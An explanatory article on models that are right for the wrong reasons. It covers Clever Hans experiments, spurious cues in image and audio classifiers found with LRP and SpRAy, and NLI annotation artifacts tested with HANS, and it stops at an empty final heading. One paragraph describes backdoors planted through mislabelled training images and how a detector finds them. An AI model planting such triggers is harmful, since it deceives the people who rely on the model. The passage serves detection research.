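# Right for the wrong reasons: trained models that rely on spurious features, and attempts to correct them

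## What does it mean for a model to be right for the wrong reasons?

A machine-learning model is right for the wrong reasons when its answers are correct but depend on something that merely accompanies the correct answer in its data. Suppose most of the horse photographs in a collection carry a photographer's tag. A model can then separate horses from other pictures by the tag alone, but it may fail on pictures without tags, and the usual way of testing models doesn't reveal this. Researchers often call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed able to do arithmetic.

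Hans was a horse belonging to a Mr von Osten, who showed him in a Berlin courtyard in 1904. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his forefoot, and in the same way appeared to read, know the calendar and recognise musical notes. Thousands of spectators, including experienced horse trainers, could find no regular signal. In September of that year, a commission of thirteen men reported that it had found no trick either. People were especially struck that Hans answered strangers while his master was away.

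Oskar Pfungst, of the Psychological Institute in Berlin, tested the horse that autumn with the psychologist Carl Stumpf. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst (1911) reported that Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody present knew it. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only the horse could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the men repeated the same sums knowing the total, he got 29 of 31. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial to rule out fatigue as the cause of the failures.

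These results showed that Hans needed something from the people around him, but not what it was. Pfungst next fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, but in only 2 of the 35 in which he certainly could not. Pfungst then found the cue by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, the questioner bent forward very slightly, and Hans started tapping. When Hans reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. Finally, Pfungst made the movements on purpose. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14 times. Stooping to write a note was enough to start Hans tapping, even when no one had asked a question.

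The earlier check, sending the master away, proved little because the strangers also knew the answers and unknowingly made the same small movements, so the horse still had its cue. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes what Pfungst did as an intervention, in which he changed one condition and watched whether the horse could still answer correctly. Counting correct answers, however many there were, could not have shown him how the horse arrived at them.

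### Classifiers, losses and test sets

Much of the work on this problem concerns classifiers, which are programs that assign an input, such as a picture, to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "horse" and "other". Developers collect a training set of many examples, each paired with its correct class (the label). An algorithm then adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, to minimize the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the labels. In a common version, cross-entropy, the classifier gives every class a probability, and the loss on one example is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct class. The loss is about 0.11 when p = 0.9 and about 2.30 when p = 0.1.

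A low loss on the training set is weak evidence that a model has learned anything general, since a model with enough parameters could have stored the examples. Developers therefore keep some labelled examples out of training and use this held-out test set to measure the trained model's accuracy, the share of examples it gets right. The training and test examples usually come from the same collection, split at random.

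Neither the loss nor the accuracy measures how the model reached its output. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) describes training as finding a substitute for the function the developer has in mind. That function turns inputs into the desired outputs, but the developer usually can't write it down, and training finds another that fits the examples. Infinitely many functions fit any training set perfectly, and the developer has only limited control over which one the algorithm finds.

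### Intended and spurious features

A feature is any property of the input, from the brightness of one pixel to the colour of a bird's wing. The intended features are the ones the designers want the answer to depend on. A spurious feature also correlates with the right answer in the training data, but the designers do not want the answer to depend on it. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Steinmann and colleagues formally define a subset of the input features as relevant to the task, and call any correlation between the target and a feature outside that subset spurious. The strength of the correlation doesn't matter, so a tag that appeared on every horse picture and on no other would still be spurious. When a model bases its decisions on such a correlation, they call this a shortcut. A model whose correct outputs rely on a spurious feature is a Clever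 Hans predictor.

Under this definition, one cannot tell from the data alone whether a feature is spurious. Steinmann and colleagues give the example of sorting photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Water in the background is spurious if the aim is to classify the bird by its own characteristics, but with the same pictures it becomes relevant, and the bill and feet irrelevant, if the aim is to classify by habitat. They also distinguish correlations that exist in the world from those that arise in collecting the data. Waterbirds really do spend more time on water, whereas a photographer's signature found only on the waterbird pictures reflects where the pictures came from. A larger and more careful sample would remove the signature's correlation with the label but would reproduce the water's.

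Statisticians use "spurious" differently, to describe a correlation in which neither quantity causes the other, as when both have a common cause or the pattern arose by chance. Bell and Wang give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which both follow the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not change the light, so the correlation is spurious in this sense, but either quantity can still be used to predict the other quite well. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on the subject and found only 12 that appealed to causation. Far more objected that the correlation fails on new data (126 papers) or is irrelevant to the task (104). Others pointed to social or medical harm (80) or to a difference from how a human would do the task (53). A paper could fall into several of these categories.

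The most common complaint is that these models fail on new data after a distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. A spurious feature may do no visible damage until such a shift breaks its link with the right answer. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) created a small example in *Right for the Right Reasons* by adding a grey patch to a corner of each image in a standard collection of handwritten digits. The shade of the patch indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Their network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% on the test, while the same kind of network scored 98% and 96% on the ordinary digits.

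### What counts as a model's reason

A model's reasons are the features its output depends on, whether or not it deliberates. The output depends on a feature if changing that feature would change the output. In Pfungst's experiments, the sum stayed at 3 plus 4 while the head movement came late, and the number of taps followed the head, so the tapping depended on the movement. Ross and colleagues apply the idea to classifiers through the input gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one element of the input changes slightly. Where the gradient is large, altering that element would affect the output.

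Dependence in this sense is a matter of degree. Removing a tag might lower the probability of "horse" from 0.98 to 0.70 without changing the model's answer. Testing only one change can also be misleading. If either the tag or the animal's shape is enough for the model to answer "horse", removing the tag from a clear picture of a horse does not change the answer. The dependence on the tag shows only when someone pastes the tag onto a picture of something else, such as a car.

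Ross and colleagues call a model accurate if most of its predictions are correct, but right for the right reasons only if the rules it has learned "generalize well and conform to domain experts' knowledge about the problem". A model's rules can meet either of these last two conditions without meeting the other.

A model can learn a rule that generalises but contradicts expert knowledge. Ross and colleagues cite a model that Caruana and others described in 2015, which predicted which pneumonia patients would return to hospital. It had learned that asthma lowers the risk, which was true in the data because patients with asthma had received better care from the start. The rule should hold for new patients as long as hospitals go on giving that care, so in this limited sense it generalises. But it contradicts what doctors know about asthma and pneumonia, and a hospital that used it to decide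 whom to treat first would withdraw the care that had made it true. Conversely, a classifier might identify horses by their outline, as an expert would wish, and still fail on horses that face the camera because its training pictures all showed them from the side.

The requirement that rules "generalize well" is also incomplete unless it specifies which data distributions they should generalize to. Bell and Wang point out that no function generalizes to every possible distribution, and that researchers rarely specify which ones they mean.

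### Why an ordinary test score cannot tell the difference

An invented example shows how little a test score may reveal. A test set contains 500 horse pictures, 475 of which have a tag, and 500 other pictures, 25 of which have one. The training set has the same proportions. One model answers "horse" whenever there is a tag and "other" otherwise. A second model uses the shape of the animal and makes occasional ordinary mistakes.

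| Group | Pictures | Correct, tag model | Correct, shape model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse with tag | 475 | 475 | 451 |
| Horse without tag | 25 | 0 | 24 |
| Other with tag | 25 | 0 | 24 |
| Other without tag | 475 | 475 | 451 |
| All pictures | 1,000 | 950 | 950 |

Both models score 95%. If the shape model had scored 92%, a developer who went by the test score would have thrown it away and kept the tag model. A bigger test set would not help. The tag model would still score 95% on a hundred thousand pictures in the same proportions, because they would repeat the coincidence that the model relies on. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) observes that, in practice, held-out data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so accuracy stays high through model selection and final evaluation.

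The rows of the table do tell the models apart. Group accuracy is accuracy computed separately for each combination of class and spurious feature, here the four rows. For the tag model the figures are 100%, 0%, 0% and 100%, which average 50%. The lowest of them, the worst-group accuracy, is 0%. The shape model averages about 95.5% over the groups, and its worst group stands at 94.9%. Ordinary accuracy hides the contrast because it weights each group by its size. If group g has n_g of the N pictures and accuracy a_g, then

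overall accuracy = Σ (n_g / N) · a_g.

Each of the two small groups has a weight of 0.025, so a model can misclassify every picture in both and lose only five percentage points of accuracy.

The same formula gives the effect of a distribution shift. The tag model is right exactly when tag and class agree, so its accuracy equals the share of pictures in which they do. If tags become equally common on horses and on other pictures, its accuracy drops to 50%, and if the original proportions are reversed, it drops to 5%. The shape model stays at about 95% in both cases. If the proportions never change, the tag model also stays at 95%, and whether it has failed in that case is a separate question. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a real classifier with excellent test accuracy that recognised many horse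 pictures by a source tag.

Group accuracy can be measured only if someone has thought of the tag and recorded whether each picture has one. Delzer and Bender report that many correction methods depend on such group labels and that labelling by hand is often infeasible. The small groups may also be too small for their accuracy to be measured reliably. In a test set of 200 pictures with the proportions above, each small group would hold five pictures, so one more or one fewer correct answer would change its accuracy by 20 points. Delzer and Bender found that this scarcity made validation data, the held-out examples developers use to choose between models, unreliable for that purpose.

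High accuracy in all four groups is good evidence that the model does not rely on the tag, but the model may still rely on grass, fences or something else that often appears with horses and that nobody recorded. Low accuracy on untagged horses could have a cause other than the missing tag. Those pictures may happen to be darker, for instance, or show the animal from further away. To find out whether the tag is responsible, one has to do what Pfungst did and change only the suspected cue, here by pasting a tag onto the 25 untagged horse pictures and seeing whether the model's answers change.

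## How were image classifiers found to rely on the wrong features?

### The tag on the horse pictures

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs labelled with 20 classes of object, including horses, boats and aeroplanes. For several years researchers used it as a standard test of image classifiers. In *Analyzing Classifiers* (2016), Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues used it to compare two classifiers of very different design.

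One of these classifiers used Fisher vectors, an older design that works from edges. It describes many small patches of a picture by the directions of their edges, and compares each patch with 256 typical patches computed from the training pictures. The Fisher vector is the long list of numbers recording the differences. The classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the products to get a score for "horse". It makes a separate list for each of eight areas (the whole picture, three strips and four quarters), so a weight can respond to a pattern in the lower left quarter alone.

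The other was a deep neural network, which passes the picture through layers of simple units called neurons. Training on examples determines what each layer responds to. The researchers took a network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and trained it further on PASCAL pictures.

They scored both by average precision, which for horses means ranking the test pictures by their horse score. The result is higher when the real horses are nearer the top, and a perfect ranking gets 100%. The network averaged 72.1% over all 20 classes and the Fisher vector classifier 60.0%. On sheep the network scored 74.0% and the Fisher vector classifier 49.6%, but on horses they were almost level, at 81.6% and 80.5%.

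The researchers then made heatmaps, which colour each pixel by how much it contributed to the score. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures in both the training and test sets had such a tag, because they came from the same online archive of horse photographs. Nobody seems to have noticed the tags in the years the collection had been used as a benchmark.

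Lapuschkin and colleagues reported in 2019 that when they cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. They also pasted the tag into a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier had correctly found no horse in the original picture, but it classified the edited one as a horse.

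These edits cover only a handful of pictures. The researchers also compared horse pictures with and without the tag across the whole test set. Consistent with the edits, the Fisher vector classifier recognized a considerably larger share of the tagged pictures than of the untagged ones, whereas the tag made little difference to the network's results.

The tag cannot be the whole explanation, because four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag. Many of these untagged pictures came from riding tournaments, and the classifier recognised those by the hurdles. It had several ways of recognising a horse picture, and most of them relied relatively little on the horse itself.

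Two other examples are at least as well known as the horse tag but are weaker evidence. In 2016 Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin described a classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They had built it to rely on snow as a demonstration, so it shows that a classifier can learn such a cue, but not how often this happens by accident. The other example, a military network that was meant to detect tanks in photographs but learned to recognise the weather, is poorly documented, and its details change between tellings. The horse tag was a real accident in a widely used collection, and anyone can check the pictures.

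### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the classifier's score for a picture among the picture's pixels. LRP works backwards from the output, one layer at a time.

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the products. Call z_ij = x_i · w_ij the product that input i contributes to neuron j. If neuron j holds an amount of relevance R_j, then LRP passes back to input i the share

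R_(i←j) = (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j,

where the sum runs over all the inputs of neuron j. The relevance of input i is the total of the shares it receives from all the neurons it feeds. The procedure begins by setting the relevance of the output equal to the score, f(x), and ends when it reaches the pixels.

The shares that a neuron passes back always add up to the relevance it held, so each layer has the same total as the one above it. This is the conservation property, and it means that the relevances of all the pixels add up to the score:

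Σ_p R_p = f(x).

An invented network has two inputs and two neurons. The first input measures how clearly a tag is visible and is 1. The second measures how clearly a horse's outline is visible and is 2. The weights into the first neuron are 3 and 0.5, so it receives 3 + 1 = 4. The weights into the second neuron are both 1, so it receives 1 + 2 = 3. The output is twice the first neuron's value plus the second's, or 8 + 3 = 11. LRP divides the 8 and the 3 as follows.

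| | Tag | Outline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to first neuron | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Relevance passed back by first neuron | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Contribution to second neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Relevance passed back by second neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Relevance of the input | 7 | 4 | 11 |

LRP divides up the score itself, assigning 7 of the 11 points to the tag and 4 to the outline. Input gradients instead measure how much the output rises when an input increases slightly, which is 7 times the increase for the tag and only 2 times for the outline.

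The simple rule gives extreme results when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 5 and −4, they sum to 1, and a neuron with relevance R_j = 1 passes back 5 and −4. The closer the sum is to zero, the larger these numbers become. Adding a small constant to the denominator limits this but loses some relevance. For the neural network, Lapuschkin and colleagues instead treated positive and negative contributions separately. The positive ones share 2R_j and the negative ones share −R_j, so the inputs in this example would get 2 and −1, which still sum to 1.

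The Fisher vector classifier works on patches rather than pixels, so Lapuschkin and colleagues spread the relevance of each patch evenly over the pixels it covers, which makes these heatmaps coarser than the network's. To check whether the maps reflected what the classifier used, they replaced parts of a picture with noise. The score fell faster when they started with the parts that LRP rated highest than when they replaced parts in random order. Researchers still dispute how far such maps can be trusted, so the experiments with the tag are better evidence than the map that led to them. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* returned to the horse pictures in 2021 with maps that also show how certain each attribution is.

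 The maps in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* marked the tag in one picture, and the rider in another, as relevant with high certainty.

Relevances can be added up over any region, so they also give a rough measure of how much a classifier uses the background. Lapuschkin and colleagues divided the average positive relevance outside the box drawn around an object by the average inside it. For boats, the ratio was 1.08 with the Fisher vector classifier and 0.28 with the network. The Fisher vector classifier was responding to the water, and it classified a shipwreck on dry land as an aeroplane. The Fisher vector classifier's ratio for horses was only 0.40, lower than for chairs or birds. A tag covers so few pixels that its relevance almost disappears in an average over the whole background, so someone relying on this ratio alone would have investigated the boats but missed the tag.

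### Spectral relevance analysis

Reading heatmaps one by one is slow, and someone who expects to see a horse may overlook a tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps of a whole class into groups, so a person only has to look at a few examples from each group.

SpRAy first computes an LRP heatmap for every picture in the class and shrinks it to a small grid, such as 20 by 20. It then links each map to the few maps most similar to it. Let W be the table with a 1 wherever two maps have a link and a 0 elsewhere, let D be the diagonal table with each map's number of links, and let L = D − W. For any list v that gives each map i a number v_i,

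vᵀLv = Σ (v_i − v_j)², summed over all linked pairs.

This sum is zero only if linked maps always have the same number. Suppose the maps fall into four groups with no links between them. Each group can then have its own number without making the sum positive, so exactly four of the eigenvalues of L (the factors by which L multiplies certain lists) are zero. Real groups usually have a few links between them, which push some of these eigenvalues slightly above zero. Four small eigenvalues followed by a jump therefore suggest four groups. A standard clustering algorithm assigns the maps to the groups, and a person looks at what the maps in each group have in common.

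SpRAy found four strategies in the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horse pictures. One relied on a horse with its rider and another on hurdles and other signs of a riding event. The other two relied on the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. The researchers found no such separate groups when they clustered the pictures themselves or the neural network's heatmaps. The groups therefore came from how the Fisher vector classifier used the pictures, not simply from similarities between the pictures.

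SpRAy also revealed a spurious feature in the neural network, which had seemed the sounder of the two models. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others by copying their border pixels outwards. On aeroplane pictures this often produced plain blue bands at the top and bottom, and one group of heatmaps centred on those bands. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this.

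The researchers tested the finding by filling the space in other ways. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score the most, while plain sky blue lowered it much less. Plain bands of a suitable colour raised the score on pictures with no aeroplane in them. The network still recognised aeroplanes mainly by their shape and used the bands as an additional cue. The researchers had introduced the bands when they prepared the pictures for training, whereas the tag was already in the photographs.

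Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, applied the method to ImageNet. Its 1,000 classes were too many to compare eigenvalues by hand, so they scored each class by how cleanly its heatmaps separate into groups and looked first at the classes with the highest scores. Among garbage trucks, one group of heatmaps centred on a watermark. Two watermarks appeared among the cartons, one in Chinese characters across the middle of the picture. For the class "stole", a kind of shawl, the heads of shop mannequins contributed strongly to the prediction.

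To find out what SpRAy misses, Anders and colleagues made ten versions of a dataset of handwritten digits. In each version they gave a fifth of the examples of one digit a distinctive colour, then trained a network on it. When they coloured every digit in the validation set, accuracy fell below 30% for five of the ten networks, and SpRAy gave the affected digit a high score in all five. But the network trained with coloured eights also tended to mistake coloured digits for eights, and SpRAy gave eight a score close to zero. Some ImageNet classes with very low scores also contained suspicious features. A high score is therefore a good reason to inspect a class more closely, but SpRAy can miss affected classes.

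They also compared SpRAy's task with the search for backdoors, which are cues that an attacker plants on wrongly labelled training pictures. An existing method for finding backdoors looks for pictures that produce unusual activity inside the network. It identified pictures with a planted grey patch perfectly when the patch was on other objects falsely labelled "airplane", but did no better than chance when the patch was on a quarter of the genuine aeroplane pictures. Tagged horse pictures are also correctly labelled, so they don't stand out from the rest of their class.

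### Chest X-rays and models trained without labels

All these classifiers learned from labelled pictures. In unsupervised learning, the training examples have no labels for the task. The model instead learns, for example, to represent pictures as lists of numbers, with similar pictures getting similar lists. Developers can then train many small classifiers on top of one such model, often called a foundation model. If the model gives pictures similar lists because they share a spurious feature, every classifier built on it may rely on that feature too.

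Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, tested whether a classifier of chest X-rays would rely on the wrong features. To imitate the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when few scans of COVID-19 patients were available, they combined two collections. One had 2,597 scans that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had collected between 1992 and 2015, before COVID-19 existed. The other had 535 scans from the website GitHub, some with the disease and some without. They used PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images, to represent the scans, and trained a small classifier on these representations.

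The classifier's accuracy, averaged over positive and negative cases, was 88.6% on the full test set but 75.2% on the GitHub scans alone. On the GitHub scans, it detected about 90% of the patients with COVID-19 but also labeled 40% of those without it as positive. It classified every NIH scan correctly, but it could do this without examining the lungs. Those scans all had the same diagnosis, so any feature that identified their source was enough.

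To see what PubMedCLIP relied on, the researchers used an extension of LRP that attributes the similarity of two images to pairs of features, one from each image. In their examples, the model treated two scans of COVID-19 patients as similar because both had text printed on them. This helps explain the false alarms, since GitHub scans could carry text whether or not the patient had the disease. The researchers mixed the sources deliberately, so the experiment shows how such a failure can arise but not how often it happens in hospitals.

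*All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) cites a study by Haynes and colleagues that tested COVID-19 classifiers more directly, by covering up the lungs. This did not affect the performance of certain models, so they must have been using something that was still visible.

Kauffmann and colleagues found similar behaviour in general-purpose models. CLIP, which learns by matching pictures with their captions, treated two garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the corner. A classifier built on it sorted eight kinds of truck with 85.0% accuracy, which fell to 80.5% when the researchers put the logo on every picture. Two other models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, used the trucks themselves, but on pictures of fish they responded mainly to the people. When the researchers kept only pictures with people and balanced the classes, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1%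 to 75.6% for BarlowTwins.

The researchers attribute the differences to how each model learns. Text inside a picture helps CLIP find the right caption. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn to match two crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle tends to appear in both.

A larger failure occurred in industrial inspection, where a model learns from pictures of good products and then has to pick out defective ones. Kauffmann and colleagues used a simple model that compares each new picture, pixel by pixel, with the nearest examples of good products. Its F1 score was 0.92, where F1 = 2PR / (P + R), P is the share of its alarms that are correct, and R is the share of defects it finds. Heatmaps showed that it responded partly to fine grain in the background, which had nothing to do with the defects. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures, which smooths out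 this grain, the F1 score fell to 0.80 and the share of defects that the model missed rose from 4% to 26%.

*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*. The preprint describes it as the first demonstration that such effects are widespread in unsupervised learning. That claim is too broad, because *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported them, at least in some cases, in every inspection model it examined. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where the team works, claims priority only for foundation models that recognise images.

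### Silence in clinical recordings

Audio classifiers can have the same problem. Researchers hope to detect illnesses such as depression and Parkinson's disease from the way people speak. In 2024 Liu and colleagues reported that a classifier could identify Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy using only the silent parts of recordings in the Pitt corpus, a widely used collection.

In September 2026 Jouaiti and Ma published an audit of five other collections. They used software to separate speech from silence, joined the silent parts, and trained the same kind of classifier on the silence and on the full recordings. No speaker appeared in both the training and the test set. In one collection, UCLASS, every speaker stutters, so the classifier had to identify where the recording was made. The table gives F1 scores, weighted by class size, for one of the three ways they turned sound into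 numbers.

| Collection | Classifier predicts | Speakers | Full recording | Silence only | Silence after noise reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired control of speech) | 15 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
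| UCLASS | Recording site | 128 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.66 |

The UCLASS result shows that silence can reveal where a recording was made. If patients and healthy speakers were recorded in different places, a classifier could separate them without using their voices. TORGO fits this pattern best. Classifiers did slightly better on its silence than on the full recordings, and noise reduction removed much of the advantage, which is consistent with background noise being part of the cue.

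The other results are less clear. Of the 275 people in DAIC-WOZ, 209 were not depressed, and a classifier that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66 on a test set with the same proportions. The scores from silence and from full recordings were both 0.74, which is not far above that. In the two Parkinson's collections, full recordings did better than silence.

Some of the test sets are also very small. Each contains about a fifth of the speakers, or roughly three people for TORGO and seven for MDVR-KCL. With another way of turning sound into numbers, the MDVR-KCL score for silence rose from 0.52 to 0.87 after noise reduction, and a few speakers could account for that change. Silence may also contain symptoms, since dysarthria affects breathing and a breath between words might count as silence.

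Jouaiti and Ma do not claim that such cues explain all of the classifiers' performance, and they did not identify the cues. In TORGO, the most important measurements concerned loudness, which depends on the microphone and its distance from the speaker. But when they adjusted all the recordings to the same loudness, the classifier still scored 0.92 on silence.

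## How did language inference models reach correct labels by matching words?

Models that read text can also rely on features that merely accompany the right answer. Researchers have studied this most closely in natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. The correct label is "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". "I live in Carrollton" is neutral towards "I have a house in Carrollton", because the speaker might rent a flat.

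Most of this work used two large datasets. The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) has about 550,000 pairs, with premises taken from photo captions. Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference (MNLI) has 392,702 training pairs, with premises from fiction, letters, telephone conversations and other sources. For both, paid online workers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label. The intended feature is the relation between the two sentences, so a model should need to read both.

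### Guessing the label from the hypothesis alone

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right for 67% of SNLI, and for 54% and 52% of the two MNLI test sets. Always choosing the most common label would have been right for about 34% of SNLI and 35% of MNLI.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same check on ten datasets with a neural network. On six of them, including SNLI (69%) and MNLI (about 55%), the network was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. On the other four, it gave the most common label every time. One of the six asks, for instance, whether someone in a described event was aware of it. The network scored 86.6% on that dataset from the hypothesis alone,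 while the best published result at the time was 80.6%.

The hypotheses gave the labels away because of how the workers wrote them. The instructions for SNLI used the premise "Two dogs are running through a field". The sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors", and the sample neutral hypothesis had some puppies running "to catch a stick". Many workers used the same tactics. They made a sentence more general to get an entailment, added a purpose to get a neutral hypothesis, and often used a negation to get a contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues identified the telling words by their pointwise mutual information with each label,

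PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ].

A word's score is zero if the word is equally common under every label, and rises as the word becomes more concentrated under one. Words such as "nobody", "never" and "nothing" scored high for contradiction. No single word identifies many labels, though. In MNLI, none of the five words most closely tied to contradiction appeared in more than 8% of the contradictory hypotheses, so the classifier must have combined many cues.

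These results show that the datasets contain a spurious feature, but a model that reads both sentences might still ignore it. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs into an easy set, which their hypothesis-only classifier labelled correctly, and a hard set, which it mislabelled. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MNLI it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. The gap suggests that the full models used the same cues as the classifier, although the hard set may also contain more pairs that are difficult for other reasons or have the wrong label. The models must also have used the premise, because a model that relied only on the classifier's cues would have got every hard pair wrong.

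Deleting the easy pairs from the training data doesn't solve the problem. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word only in neutral and entailed hypotheses, where it becomes a cue for those labels. Having language models write the hypotheses doesn't solve it either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also did well on data from three language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on the other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, so the models' hypotheses seem to share patterns that differ from those in SNLI.

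### The HANS test

Some cues involve both sentences. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses in SNLI used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Since the three labels are about equally common, roughly 96% of such hypotheses are entailments (8.8 out of 8.8 + 0.2 + 0.2). A model could therefore do well on these pairs by checking for shared words.

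In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested for three such rules, which they called heuristics. A model using the lexical overlap heuristic answers "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. The subsequence heuristic is a special case that requires the words to appear there as an unbroken string. The constituent heuristic is a further special case that requires the string to be a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause.

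| Heuristic | Succeeds | Fails | MNLI pairs that support it | MNLI pairs that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced | 1,274 | 72 |
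| Constituent | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted → The judges shouted | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept | 1,004 | 58 |

The counts come from the MNLI training set, and each row includes the pairs in the rows below it. The lexical overlap heuristic is right for 89% of the pairs it applies to. Its 261 exceptions make up less than a thousandth of the training set, so getting them wrong barely affects a model's training accuracy. The exceptions are also weak evidence against the heuristic, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", and a model could handle those with a separate rule about negation.

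An ordinary MNLI test set contains just as few exceptions, so McCoy and colleagues built a test set in which half the pairs are exceptions. They called it Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems, or HANS, the same name as the Berlin horse. For each heuristic, they wrote five templates that agree with it and five that contradict it. In one template, the premise is "The [noun] near the [noun] [verb]" and the hypothesis is the second noun followed by the verb. They generated 1,000 pairs from each of the thirty templates.

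They also controlled for other reasons a model might succeed or fail. Every noun was a plausible subject and object for the verbs around it, so a model could not reject a hypothesis just for being absurd, such as one in which a book reads a student. They used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each relevant construction when a pair depended on a verb's grammar, as with "believed" followed by a whole clause. They made sure that pairs written for one heuristic did not fall under a narrower one. HANS has only two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", because it was often unclear whether a pair was neutral or contradictory. Answers of "neutral" and "contradiction" both count as "non-entailment", and random guessing would score 50%.

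### How four models did

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) matches words between the two sentences and ignores word order. ESIM reads each sentence in order, and SPINN combines words into phrases according to a grammatical analysis. BERT had already learned from a very large amount of text, partly by predicting missing words, before the researchers fine-tuned it (trained it further) on MNLI. The table gives accuracy in percent.

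| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailed: overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | HANS, not entailed: overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

All four models answered "entailment" to nearly everything in HANS. The group accuracies show that they were almost always right on the half of the test where that was the correct label and almost always wrong on the other half. Overall accuracy would have hidden most of this, since it was about 50% for DA and 55% for BERT, close to what guessing would give.

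BERT's error rate varied with sentence structure. It correctly rejected 39% of the non-entailed pairs with conjunctions, such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" followed by "The actor saw the doctor", but none of those in which the hypothesis swapped subject and object. The 39% overstates how well BERT handled conjunctions, because it also wrongly rejected 23% of the conjunction pairs in which the hypothesis did follow. BERT correctly rejected about half of the hypotheses that repeated a clause after "if" or "unless", but none that repeated the rest of the sentence. For example, it accepted that "The lawyer danced" follows from "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced".

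To find out whether HANS was too hard, the researchers gave part of it to people. Three linguists unfamiliar with the project averaged 97%. Ninety-five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website averaged 76%, whereas workers there had scored 92% on MNLI in an earlier study. The 76% excludes another 105 workers who failed simple control questions, so it may overstate how well people in general would do. The workers scored 75% on entailed pairs and 77% on non-entailed ones, so they found the test difficult but, unlike the models, did not favour "entailment".

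### What the scores prove about the models' rules

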